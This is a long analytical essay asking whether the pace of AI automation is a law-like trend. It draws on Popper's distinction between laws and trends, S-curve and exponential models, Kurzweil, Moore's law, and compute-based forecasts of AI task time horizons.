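# Is the Rate of AI Automation a Law-Like Trend, and What Would Count as Evidence Against It?

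## What a law-like trend in automation would be

Automation is the transfer of tasks from people to machines. For most of its history it reached manual and clerical routines such as spinning, lifting, sorting and adding up. Artificial intelligence (AI), above all software that learns from large bodies of text, has extended it to translating, programming and drafting. Forecasters disagree about whether the speed of this advance is law-like. Some treat it as a regularity that they can extend into the future, because they think it follows from how technology in general develops. Others think it will last only while chips, data, money and political permission keep growing, and that it could slow, stop or reverse. The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who disagree about AI's future mostly disagree about how technology changes over long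 periods, and much less about the machines. If they are right, the words "rate", "trend" and "law" need to be defined before any data can help.

### General-purpose technologies

Forecasters who expect the advance to continue often class AI with steam, electricity and computing as a general-purpose technology. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg said such technologies have three properties, which Jovanovic and Rousseau restate and try to measure in *General Purpose Technologies* (2005). The technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving so that its users' costs keep falling, and makes new products and processes easier to invent.

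Electricity is the standard example. New York had a large central power station by 1882, but Jovanovic and Rousseau start the electric era in 1894, when electricity supplied about one percent of the horsepower in the median American manufacturing industry. Factories adopted it fastest between 1899 and 1919, and net adoption levelled off around 1929. Textile mills at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old shafts that drove the looms. Central power grids and machines with their own motors spread widely after 1915. Patent and trademark grants were also higher in these years, which fits the third property. Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies have all three properties to some degree, so the class has no clear boundary, and belonging to it does not by itself determine a rate of growth.

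### Three things "the rate of automation" can mean

The capability trend is how fast AI systems become able to do longer, harder or more numerous tasks in tests. The automatable share is the share of work tasks that existing systems could do to an acceptable standard. Realised automation is the share of work tasks that machines actually do. People often treat these three as interchangeable, but they can move at very different speeds.

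Suppose a translation system makes 16 serious errors per hundred sentences of legal text, and that number halves each year to 8, 4, 2 and then 1. Its capability is improving quickly, but if a court accepts no more than one error per hundred sentences, the automatable share of that court's translation work stays at zero for three years and jumps in the fourth. Realised automation may not rise even then, because the court's rules may still require a sworn human translator.

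The history of translation partly fits this pattern. A translator quoted by Michigan Public (2024) says machine translation improved markedly around 2016, when neural systems arrived, which learn from large collections of translated text. Anyone with a phone can now use such tools for little or no money. American jobs for translators and interpreters still grew by 49.4% between 2008 and 2018, largely because of globalization, but this is limited evidence because most of that decade came before the improvement. More relevantly, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 73,900 such jobs in 2025 and expects 2% growth by 2035 (*Interpreters and Translators*). The trade publication Slator notes that the Bureau had earlier expected 3%. It also notes that the Bureau attributes the survival of many of these jobs to machine output still being worse than human work in most cases, which is a judgement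 about the automatable share.

Job counts are a poor measure of realised automation, though, because a translator who corrects a machine's draft has handed over the drafting but kept the job. A headcount can also miss signs of pressure. AI Directory, citing figures from the *Financial Times*, reports that translators' share of American employment is almost 20% below its peak and that one translator's rates per word had roughly halved. Capability in translation has clearly outpaced job losses, but how far it has outpaced the loss of tasks to machines is much less certain.

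Measuring that gap requires looking directly at use. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), the AI company Anthropic proposed a measure called observed exposure, which identifies the tasks that language models could in theory speed up and that also show automated use at work. Angelo (2026) reported in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* that actual adoption is a fraction of what the tools could do. The measure is limited because it draws on the use of Anthropic's own model, Claude, and because speeding up a task is a lower bar than doing it acceptably. But it does at least distinguish potential automation from actual use.

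### Shapes of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. If its size at the start is x₀ and its doubling time is d, its size after time t is x₀ · 2^(t/d). If AI systems can finish one-hour tasks today and that length doubles every six months, they would be able to finish four-hour tasks in a year and sixteen-hour tasks in two.

An S-curve starts out nearly exponential, passes an inflection point and levels off at a ceiling. In the most common form, the logistic curve, the proportional growth rate is r(1 − x/K), where x is the quantity, r its initial growth rate and K the ceiling. At 5% of the ceiling, the quantity still grows at 95% of its initial rate, a difference that noisy data will easily hide. At half the ceiling, it grows at half the initial rate, and the slowdown is easy to see.

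The automatable share and realised automation are fractions that cannot exceed 100%, so neither can grow exponentially for long. However, the automation hazard, the fraction of the tasks still done by people that machines take over in a year, could stay constant. With a constant hazard of 10%, and starting from nothing, machines would do 10% of the tasks after one year, 65% after ten and 88% after twenty. Realised automation would grow more slowly each year even though the hazard stayed the same.

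Any term for a trend's failure therefore needs to specify the quantity it describes. A slowdown is growth at a lower rate, a halt is no growth, and a reversal is the loss of an existing capability or use. In the example above, the yearly gain in realised automation slows down but the hazard does not. According to Jovanovic and Rousseau, steam's share of horsepower in American manufacturing rose and fell within 50 to 60 years, which was a full reversal for steam power. Mechanised work did not reverse, because electric motors replaced steam.

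### Laws and trends

The question depends on a distinction between laws and trends that Karl Popper drew in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The book argues against the belief that history follows laws that theorists can use to predict its course. A law is universal, meaning that a certain result follows whenever certain conditions hold, while a trend is a fact about one period of history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that a trend itself needs explaining and may change or reverse when the conditions that produced it change.

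Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reproduces Popper's example of how laws and conditions together explain an event. A thread that can carry one pound snaps when somebody hangs two pounds on it. Explaining this requires both a law about threads of that make and the fact about the weight. On this account, nobody can deduce next year's growth from past growth. The deduction requires a law that connects growth with its causes and the fact that those causes will still be present next year.

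Popper accepted that trends exist and that some have explanations, but he objected to what he called absolute trends, which people treat as free of any conditions. Marx had described a tendency for means of production to accumulate, and Popper answered that it would be unlikely to persist in a rapidly shrinking population. He advised people to keep trying to imagine the circumstances in which a favourite trend would disappear.

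Popper argued that astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, and that historians cannot do the same because human society is none of these. From this, the sociologist Z. A. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, drew a distinction between a forecast, which extends a trend on the assumption that conditions stay as they are, and a prediction, which is derived from a law and known conditions. A correct prediction supports the law it was derived from, but a correct forecast shows only that the trend continued for a while longer. A forecaster who correctly extends a trend in AI progress by a year has therefore gained less evidence for a law than it may seem.

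The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hudelson, who argued in 1980 that Popper never showed that laws of social development are impossible or unknowable. The objection seems fair, but it leaves the burden of proof where Popper put it. Anyone who says that automation follows a law has to state that law, not just point to a long run of past growth.

### Predicting a rate without predicting discoveries

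Popper also made a more ambitious argument, which bears on AI because AI improves through research. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post by naimisha_forest, summarizes it from the 1957 preface. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, because anyone who knew a future discovery today would already have made it. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history. Popper accepted that economists can still predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, since the argument applies only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome.

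Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the key step is true by definition. Defining "future knowledge" as what people do not know now does not settle how much of it there will be or stop anyone from guessing correctly what people will come to accept. Others reply that people can foresee a general idea without foreseeing the details. Early in the twentieth century, some people foresaw television without knowing how to build a set. The computer scientist Vernor Vinge went much further. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1983 he held that the Singularity, a point at which accelerating technology transforms human life beyond recognition, was more certain than the technical processes that would lead to it.

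For automation, the reply has to be about rates. Nobody can say which atom in a lump of radium will decay next, yet radium's half-life is constant. So unpredictable events can occur at a predictable rate. But atoms decay independently of one another and in the same way everywhere, whereas discoveries build on earlier ones and cost money, and the easy ones may come first. The reply refutes the claim that a steady rate of AI progress is impossible, but it gives no reason to think that the rate is steady.

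### Other things being equal

Few regularities outside basic physics hold without exception. Economists say that a higher price lowers the quantity people buy, other things being equal, and they don't abandon the law when a sudden fashion raises both price and sales. Philosophers call these *ceteris paribus* laws. Such a law is legitimate if the person using it can say which other things matter and check them separately. Otherwise, any exception can be explained away by saying that something else changed. The claim that AI capability grows steadily as long as computing power does meets this standard, because computing power can be measured separately from capability.

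Adding conditions to a law after its predictions fail can make it untestable. Popper thought that this had happened to Marxism, which began as a testable theory but was revised by its defenders after each failed prediction. He asked scientists to agree beforehand on what would refute their theories. The philosopher Imre Lakatos replied that working scientists are rarely that strict, and have good reason not to be. If astronomers hadn't found Neptune where Newton's theory placed it, they would have looked for something hiding the planet before giving up the theory. Similarly, one year that misses the prediction should not be enough to reject a law of automation, but several such years should be if defenders explain each one with a new condition.

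The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a different problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date, so we cannot determine from the data alone how a pattern will continue. Goodman proposed preferring terms that people have long used in successful predictions.

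The same problem arises with growth curves, without any invented words. A pure exponential, an S-curve with a distant ceiling and an exponential that breaks off two years from now can all fit the same points, and more early data barely helps to tell them apart. Goodman's answer doesn't settle much here, because exponentials and S-curves both have a long record in technology. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is the famous exponential, while the adoption of electricity levelled off. The American historian Henry Adams is an example of how extrapolation can go wrong. According to Fisher and Severini, he started in 1904 from the doubling rate of coal extraction, proposed a general "Law of Acceleration", later extended it to thought, and concluded that progress would turn into a vertical line by 2025 at the latest.

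### Four tests

A trend in automation would be law-like if it passed four tests. The first is that the doubling time, or the hazard, stays the same within measurement error over many periods, for a quantity the forecaster named in advance. Electricity adoption fails this test because it was fast until 1919 and much slower afterwards. Stability is the easiest test to pass, since an S-curve passes it while it is far below its ceiling.

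For a trend to be law-like, we must also understand its cause well enough to derive its rate. "Technology builds on itself" is compatible with a doubling every four months or every forty years, so it explains growth but not its rate. A good causal account would also imply whether growth has a ceiling, which would help distinguish between rival continuations of the trend.

A forecaster also has to state the scope of the claim, including which of the three quantities it covers, for which tasks and places, and up to what level. Steady growth in test scores on programming problems and steady automation of nursing are separate claims, and evidence for one does little to support the other.

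The hardest test of a law-like trend is whether it holds when conditions change. A law should hold in circumstances nobody has yet observed, including a fall in investment or a shortage of chips. If a trend has a stable rate, a known cause and a stated scope but fails once an input stops growing, it is a conditional regularity, and a forecaster can still plan with it by watching that input. However, a record from years when money, chips and data all grew together can't show what happens when one of them stops growing.

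## The case that steady automation follows from a general tendency of technology

People who expect automation to continue because of how technology develops differ in how much they claim. Some assert a law of history that progress as a whole accelerates even when particular machines stop improving. Others argue that physical constraints and economic incentives make full automation inevitable. More cautious forecasters claim only that extending past trends has worked better than expert judgement, which makes it a sensible default.

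### Acceleration as a law of history

Henry Adams's extrapolation from coal is an early example. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), he estimated that the useful power the world got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because people mined more coal and partly because better engines got three or four times as much power from each ton. He checked the rate against ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could cross the ocean on a 30,000-horsepower steamer, and halving that figure every ten years back to 1835 gave 234 horsepower, which he considered accurate enough.

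The rest of Adams's law had much weaker support. He suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century and said the period mattered little until people admitted the acceleration itself. He chose a formula of squares for the growth of the mind because it was simple, and conceded that any other would do as well. He nevertheless called the law "definite and constant as any law of mechanics" and expected Americans in 2000 to control unlimited power.

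If the power of his steamers had kept doubling every ten years, a ship in 2005 would have had about 31 million horsepower, and no ship comes anywhere near that. A defender could reply that ships are the wrong test because aircraft replaced ocean liners.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil built a theory on this kind of reply. As Fisher and Severini explain, he accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but argues that each one also helps people build the next, whose curve is steeper, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. He calls this the law of accelerating returns and extends it from the Big Bang to a merger of human and machine intelligence that he predicts for the mid-2040s.

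His best evidence is impressive but much narrower, since it is a single data series about one kind of machine. Kurzweil estimated how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy from 1900 onwards. The writer Kevin Kelly reports in *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* (The Technium, 2009) that this number grew exponentially for 109 years, through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. For most of that time nobody knew about the trend, so nobody could have been trying to keep it going.

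### Three S-curves in succession

To see where the steady growth comes from, suppose three technologies do the same job, and each improves tenfold every five years while it is far below its performance ceiling. Their ceilings are 10, 100 and 1,000 units, and they reach half of those ceilings in years 10, 20 and 30, respectively. Users always choose the best one available.

| Year | Technology A | Technology B | Technology C | Best available |
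|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 15 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 1.0 | 9 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 50 | 9.9 | 50 |
| 25 | 10 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| 30 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 500 |
| 35 | 10 | 100 | 909 | 909 |
| 40 | 10 | 100 | 990 | 990 |

Between years 10 and 30, the best available performance grows tenfold per decade, doubling about every three years, even though A and B both level off. No technology D arrives after year 30, so performance grows by slightly less than a factor of two over the next decade.

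The steady rate comes entirely from the assumptions that a successor matures every ten years and that its ceiling is ten times higher. If C matured ten years later, performance would rise by only about 10% between years 25 and 35, and an observer could easily take this for a permanent plateau. The first two curves don't guarantee that C will arrive on time, or at all.

A better technology does not always follow when the current one reaches its limit. Scott Alexander's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) gives the airspeed record as an example. Three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, raised the record until ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop anything better, so the record still stands.

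The forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. But forecasters who look for ceilings can also set them too low, as Modis did. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, though he called the figure notional. Fisher and Severini put American internet use at around 92% and still rising.

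A theory of successive technologies also needs a fixed measure of performance. Kelly points out that Moore began by counting components per square inch, then switched to transistors, and that people now count transistors per dollar. *It's Time to Redefine Moore's Law Again* (2017) concludes that Moore's law cannot end, because its definition keeps changing. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore’s Law*, defines it by what manufacturers put on silicon wafers and considers it over after fifty years. Both can be right, which makes it hard to call the trend a law. If forecasters can choose the measure afterwards, they will nearly always find something that is still growing exponentially.

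### Constraints and incentives

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) reach an equally strong conclusion in *The future of AI is already written*, without appealing to a law of cosmic history. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses now. They also founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy.

Barnett and colleagues start from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses, or light a house with electricity before learning to generate it. These dependencies form a "tech tree", a term from strategy games. They think people discover its branches rather than design them.

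Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is independent discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately discovered how to smelt aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain a month later. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that such multiple discoveries were normal and that discoveries made only once needed special explanation. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model at the level of GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

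Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that had no contact, and infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. When Hernán Cortés arrived in Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, cities on rectangular grids, currency, the concept of zero and officials who collected taxes.

The argument for full automation then relies on competition. Proponents accept that countries can restrict a technology such as nuclear power, which has good substitutes, but argue that they can't restrict one that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. They think AI that replaces workers offers such advantages because human labour would no longer limit output. A better vacuum still needs a cleaner in the room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Proponents conclude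 that, since machines can in principle do any task, firms and countries that refuse to automate will fall behind, and barriers will only delay full automation.

### What convergence leaves open

Even if every step of this argument were correct, it would establish only what people eventually invent, not how quickly they invent it. Simultaneous discovery is evidence that individual inventors are replaceable, but not that the conditions they worked in are. Hall and Héroult discovered the aluminium process independently, so it did not depend on either man. But both drew on the same body of chemistry at the same time, so their case is little evidence of what would have happened if that chemistry had come fifty years later.

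We could get a rate from the tech tree only if inventions followed their prerequisites after a short, regular lag. GPT-4 fits this, since it came two years after there was enough computing power for it, but other lags are far longer. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia before 3000 BC and in Mesoamerica roughly two thousand years later. Both regions arrived at the same invention, but nobody could have used one date to predict the other.

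Luke Drago, who co-founded a company that builds AI to assist people, gives more examples in *Technocalvinism*. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The usual explanation is that they lacked draught animals, but Drago answers that they could have pushed carts by hand. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. People also lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two millennia. The Aztec wheel is the most relevant of these examples to automation, because the Aztecs had the device and still didn't put it to work.

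The same invention can also have different effects in different places. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it was much less useful to them than to European printers because Chinese script has thousands of characters.

Barnett and colleagues can answer all of this by saying that they meant the long run, in which wheels, writing and good concrete did spread almost everywhere. But they also write that people can hasten full automation or wait for others to do it, and that barriers can delay it. If so, the rate of automation depends on what people do. Their argument therefore supports the claim that full automation will eventually happen, but gives almost no support to a steady doubling time or a constant automation hazard.

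Drago also accuses Barnett and colleagues of narrowing their thesis halfway through. They begin by saying that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, and later limit this to technologies with a decisive advantage. He calls the result unfalsifiable, because they can dismiss any technology that people failed to develop as lacking a decisive advantage. This seems only partly fair. An economist could estimate the size of an advantage and the quality of the substitutes before knowing the outcome. But Barnett and colleagues judge their historical cases after the outcomes are known, so those cases cannot count as successful predictions.

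A separate dispute is whether people can change the order of inventions. Drago's best example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with coal. Producers learned to make it more cheaply as they made more, and it is now competitive. If AI that assists workers improves in the same way, early customers could help decide whether it stays competitive with AI that replaces workers. Drago also points out that OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return, so ordinary economic incentives can't fully explain the timing of the AI boom. These examples don't show that AI that assists workers will prevail, and Drago admits he can't guarantee it.

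A serious weakness of the incentive argument is that it assumes humanity will remain as badly coordinated as it has been. Its examples come from rival states and firms that could not make or enforce agreements, so they would be a poor guide if governments became better at doing so. A weaker objection is that people who believed automation was inevitable would not need to recruit engineers, just as Marx would not have needed to call for a revolution. But an outcome can be inevitable because enough people will always want to work for it.

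### A fixed course with a variable slope

Kelly's essay on Moore's law is more useful on rates because he separates the direction of progress from its speed. Gordon Moore and the engineer Carver Mead, who named the law, both considered it largely a self-fulfilling prophecy. Chip companies believed in the curve, published a road map based on it and told their engineers to keep up. Kelly doubts that belief alone explains the curve. The density of magnetic storage began growing exponentially in 1956, almost a decade before Moore published his observation. DNA sequencing costs were also falling when the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published his curves for them, even though reviewers said they knew of no evidence of an exponential decline.

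Kelly also argued that if belief were enough, solar panels would have improved as fast as chips, and by 2009 they had not. That argument has not held up well, since on Drago's account solar power became competitive after people put money and talent into it. This is closer to what Moore and Mead would have expected.

The rates of improvement changed a great deal. IBM raised the density of its hard disks by about 25% a year for three and a half decades, then ordered its engineers to reach 60% after smaller competitors began to catch up. By the late 1990s the rate exceeded 100%. According to Larry Roberts, an architect of the early internet, the cost of sending data halved every 79 months before American deregulation around 1993 and every 12 months afterwards, once optical fibre was in place. Moore recalled that chipmakers moved to a new generation every two years instead of every three to get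 ahead of competitors.

Kelly concludes that the progress described by Moore's law was inevitable but that economics set its rate. This is probably the most defensible form of technological determinism, but it does not imply a steady rate. A trend whose doubling time can fall from 79 months to 12 after a change in regulation and equipment is at best a regularity that holds under certain conditions.

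Kelly says that most technical progress is neither exponential nor steady. Steel, for example, does not get exponentially harder, and electric motors do not spin exponentially faster. Nearly all his examples of lasting exponential growth involve making things smaller, where energy is less of a constraint. The chips that run AI clearly fit this pattern. But the difficulty of the tasks that AI systems can do isn't a physical ratio like transistors per dollar, so we need separate evidence that it grows in the same way.

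### The straight line as a default

The most modest case rests on the record of people who wrongly predicted that a trend would slow, and it doesn't depend on a general theory of technology. IBM scientists predicted in 1978 that Moore's law had ten years left, and in 1988 they again predicted that it had ten years left. In 1964, a Westinghouse executive predicted that manufacturers would fit 250,000 logic gates on a wafer within about ten years. Moore himself thought this was ridiculous, but the industry managed it.

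Astral Codex Ten adds more recent cases. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to flatten, and energy forecasters repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to slow. In an early 2026 paper, researchers at the Wharton School fitted curves to a graph by METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, and predicted that progress would level off. The next model released was well above their curve. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* uses the same paper to illustrate "exponential blindness", the habit of underestimating AI progress. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked forecasts based on straight lines on graphs, but in 2026 its author added a note saying that he seemed to have been wrong.

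Alexander turns this into a rule for people who know nothing about what drives a trend. He uses Lindy's law, which takes a trend's age as the best guess for how much longer it will last. In its simplest form, a trend that has lasted t years has a probability of t/(t + s) of lasting another s years. If AI's current trend began in 2019, it was seven years old in 2026 and had a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting two more years. The remaining 22% is the chance Alexander gives of an earlier end. The trend's chance of lasting another seven years was 50%.

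This is a reasonable default, but it is much weaker than a law. The result depends heavily on when the trend last changed. If progress had changed pace two years ago, the same formula would give a 50% chance of another change within two years. That change could go in either direction, so the formula gives no reason to expect a slowdown rather than an acceleration. Alexander himself says that understanding the process behind a trend is better than using the rule.

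The record of successful extrapolations is also less impressive than it looks, because people remember the ones that worked. Kelly gives examples that failed. American railway track doubled every decade for 60 years, and extending that trend from 1890 would have given hundreds of millions of kilometres a century later, but the country ended up with fewer than 400,000. In 1975, to show how ridiculous such exercises could be, Moore extended the growth of silicon wafers and got a diameter of nearly two metres by 2000, whereas the industry reached 30 centimetres.

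Even Kelly's most striking example of a successful forecast is less clear than it seems. He says the US Air Force plotted speed records in 1953 and found that the curve implied orbital speed within four years. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. But on his figures, the record rose from 6.8 km/h in 1903 to 1,215 km/h in 1953, doubling about every seven years. Orbital speed is about 28,000 km/h, so at a constant doubling time it would have been some 30 years away. The forecast therefore required a curve that rose faster than an exponential. The airspeed record later levelled off.

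A fair test would start with a list of trends chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. Without such a list, these stories support extending a trend for a few doubling times, especially against an expert who expects it to bend but can't explain why. They don't support extending it until machines do all human work.

Not everyone who expects full automation relies on this method. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that forecasters should supplement extrapolation from current capabilities with reasoning about how difficult tasks are, using evidence such as the resources of the human brain and the availability of training data. Someone can therefore be confident that full automation will come while putting little weight on the trend line.

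### A dispute about history

Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". In their scheme, Kurzweil is a strong transformationalist because he treats the outcome as certain, and Barnett and colleagues would belong with him. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is a weak transformationalist because he thinks the outcome is likely if current trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. Modis is a weak skeptic who also makes long-range forecasts but uses a different curve. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu, doubt that anyone can usefully forecast so far ahead. Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years.

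On this account, the camps differ over whether intelligence can be non-biological, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether innovation will keep overcoming bottlenecks. The last of these most directly affects the rate of progress. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, accelerates if innovations grow faster, and stays steady only if the two roughly balance.

Kurzweil and Modis used much of the same data but reached different conclusions, which is good evidence that views of history account for much of the disagreement. But Fisher and Severini go too far when they say that the answers to these questions cannot be scientifically proven. Nobody can test in one normal career a law that runs from the Big Bang to the 2040s, but a forecast that names a quantity, a doubling time and a date can fail within months, as the Wharton forecast did.

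They also observe that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. Moore and Mead explained the progress of chips in much the same way. If they are right, what looks like a tendency of technology is partly investors' willingness to keep paying for it, which can change.

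## The case that the trend lasts only as long as its causes

If AI progress depends on investors' willingness to fund it, forecasters should look at what that funding buys. Some researchers treat the capability trend as a result of growth in computing power, so they forecast computing power first and work out capability from it. Others expect computing power or another input to run short within a few years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think capability curves are the wrong thing to extend, because organisations change much more slowly than AI systems improve.

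### Computing power and task length

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn the idea of a conditional trend into an equation. They measure capability by the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while computing power also grew exponentially. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. This gives

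growth of time horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. They estimate ε at about 0.45. Ten times as much effective compute would then make the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon would take about 4.6 times as much.

Algorithms don't improve by themselves, though. Whitfill and colleagues borrow a model from growth economics in which researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and new ideas may get harder to find as old ones accumulate. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency then grows in proportion to the computing power that researchers spend on experiments. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, the equation becomes

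growth of time horizon = c × growth of total research compute

where c is a constant. If the growth rate of computing power halves, so does that of the horizon, and a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen. If computing power stops growing, researchers can still find improvements with the machines they have, but the doubling time gets longer and longer.

Two quantities can grow together without one causing the other, so Whitfill and colleagues also looked within families of models. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes, which their developers trained with much the same algorithms but different amounts of computing power. After allowing for differences between families and tests, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in 30 data points. Correcting for how well developers had balanced model size against data raised this to 95%. This evidence is helpful but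 thin, because it covers only two families, most of the horizons are estimates from other tests, and the curve flattened somewhat for the largest models.

The numbers also pass a rough check. Whitfill and colleagues cite a separate estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 0.95 times as fast as experimental compute. Combined with their ε, this implies that c is about 0.9. OpenAI's time horizon and research compute grew at nearly the same rate, which would make c about 1. The agreement may be partly luck, because Whitfill and colleagues' range for yearly algorithmic improvement runs from a factor of 2 to a factor of 37.

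They then applied the equation to OpenAI's own 2025 projections of its computing budget, in which growth slows around 2028. With that slowdown, AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. If ε falls as computing power grows, as the flattening suggests it might, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven. But the forecast can be no more accurate than the budget projections it uses, which companies can revise within months.

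The equation leaves out the possibility that AI systems will do much of the research. Adding human researchers changes little, since halving the growth of computing power would still cut the growth of the horizon by about 45%. But AI researchers could multiply much faster than human staff, and algorithms might then improve quickly without more chips. The futurist Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

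Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports a METR study which found that by October 2026 Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Some sceptics replied that the company's spending on computing power seemed to be growing even faster. If they are right, the acceleration contradicts a fixed doubling time but fits a conditional regularity well. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic removed much of the data from the public version of the study.

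People who hold this view accept that the length of tasks AI can complete has grown exponentially. They even propose a law of their own, a stable relation between effective compute and task length. They deny only that task length will keep doubling on schedule regardless of what happens to its inputs.

### Why failures might become rarer at a steady rate

None of this explains why more effective compute should let AI systems complete longer tasks. Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, suggests that long tasks are hard because they contain more subtasks, each of which can go wrong. A system that fails at a fraction h of subtasks completes a task of n subtasks with probability (1 − h)^n. With a failure rate of 2%, it succeeds at 82% of tasks with ten subtasks, about half of those with 34 and 36% of those with 50. When h is small,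 the 50% horizon is about 0.69/h subtasks, so halving the failure rate doubles the horizon. If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, the failure rate must be halving at the same intervals.

Sourbut tentatively attributes the falling failure rate to data. A system rarely fails on a subtask if it has learned from many similar ones, and developers have trained systems on exponentially growing amounts of data. If each doubling of relevant data cuts the failure rate by the same proportion, the horizon grows exponentially for as long as the data does.

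Sourbut compares his mechanism with Wright's law, under which each doubling of a product's cumulative output lowers its cost by a similar percentage. Wright's law yields Moore's law when production grows exponentially, but it also predicts how costs will change when production grows in some other way. Sourbut's mechanism has the same advantage over a trend line fitted to dates.

Steady growth could also come from how developers fix failures. Suppose each new model removes 30% of the remaining failures, starting with the most common. The horizon then doubles about every two releases, even without more data. The pace would depend on how often companies release models and how many kinds of failure their engineers can fix each time.

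These mechanisms make different predictions. If Sourbut is right, practice on software and mathematics should help little with robotics, medical discovery or dealing with people, where examples are scarcer. Rapid progress in those fields without much new data would be evidence against his explanation. He also concedes that his model doesn't straightforwardly explain why systems do better when they reason about a problem for longer.

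The assumption of a constant failure rate is also doubtful. The philosopher Toby Ord introduced it when he fitted METR's data with a constant chance of failure for each minute that a human would need. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord says that an essay by Gus Hamilton has since shown fairly convincingly that the risk declines as a task goes on. Hamilton's estimate of how long a task systems can complete 99% of the time differs from METR's by a factor of 20. This difference matters for automation because many employers need reliability closer to 99% than to 50%.

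### How one scarce input can stop growth

Two inputs are complements when neither is much use without the other. A workshop with 100 bicycle frames and 60 wheels can make only 30 bicycles, and more frames wouldn't change that. If AI progress works like this, it can grow only as fast as its slowest-growing input.

How much a shortage of one input matters depends on how easily another can replace it. Suppose computing power quadruples every year while useful data grows by 10%. If the two are strict complements, like bicycle frames and wheels, their combined contribution grows by only 10% a year, so the shortage of data almost stops growth. If their contribution instead equals the square root of their product, it grows 2.1-fold each year, and the shortage only slows growth.

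Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. If the elasticity is below one, a fixed input limits output however much the other inputs grow, but at one or above it doesn't. Whitfill and colleagues use an elasticity of exactly one when they add human researchers to their model, so a shortage of either researchers or chips slows progress in the model without ending it.

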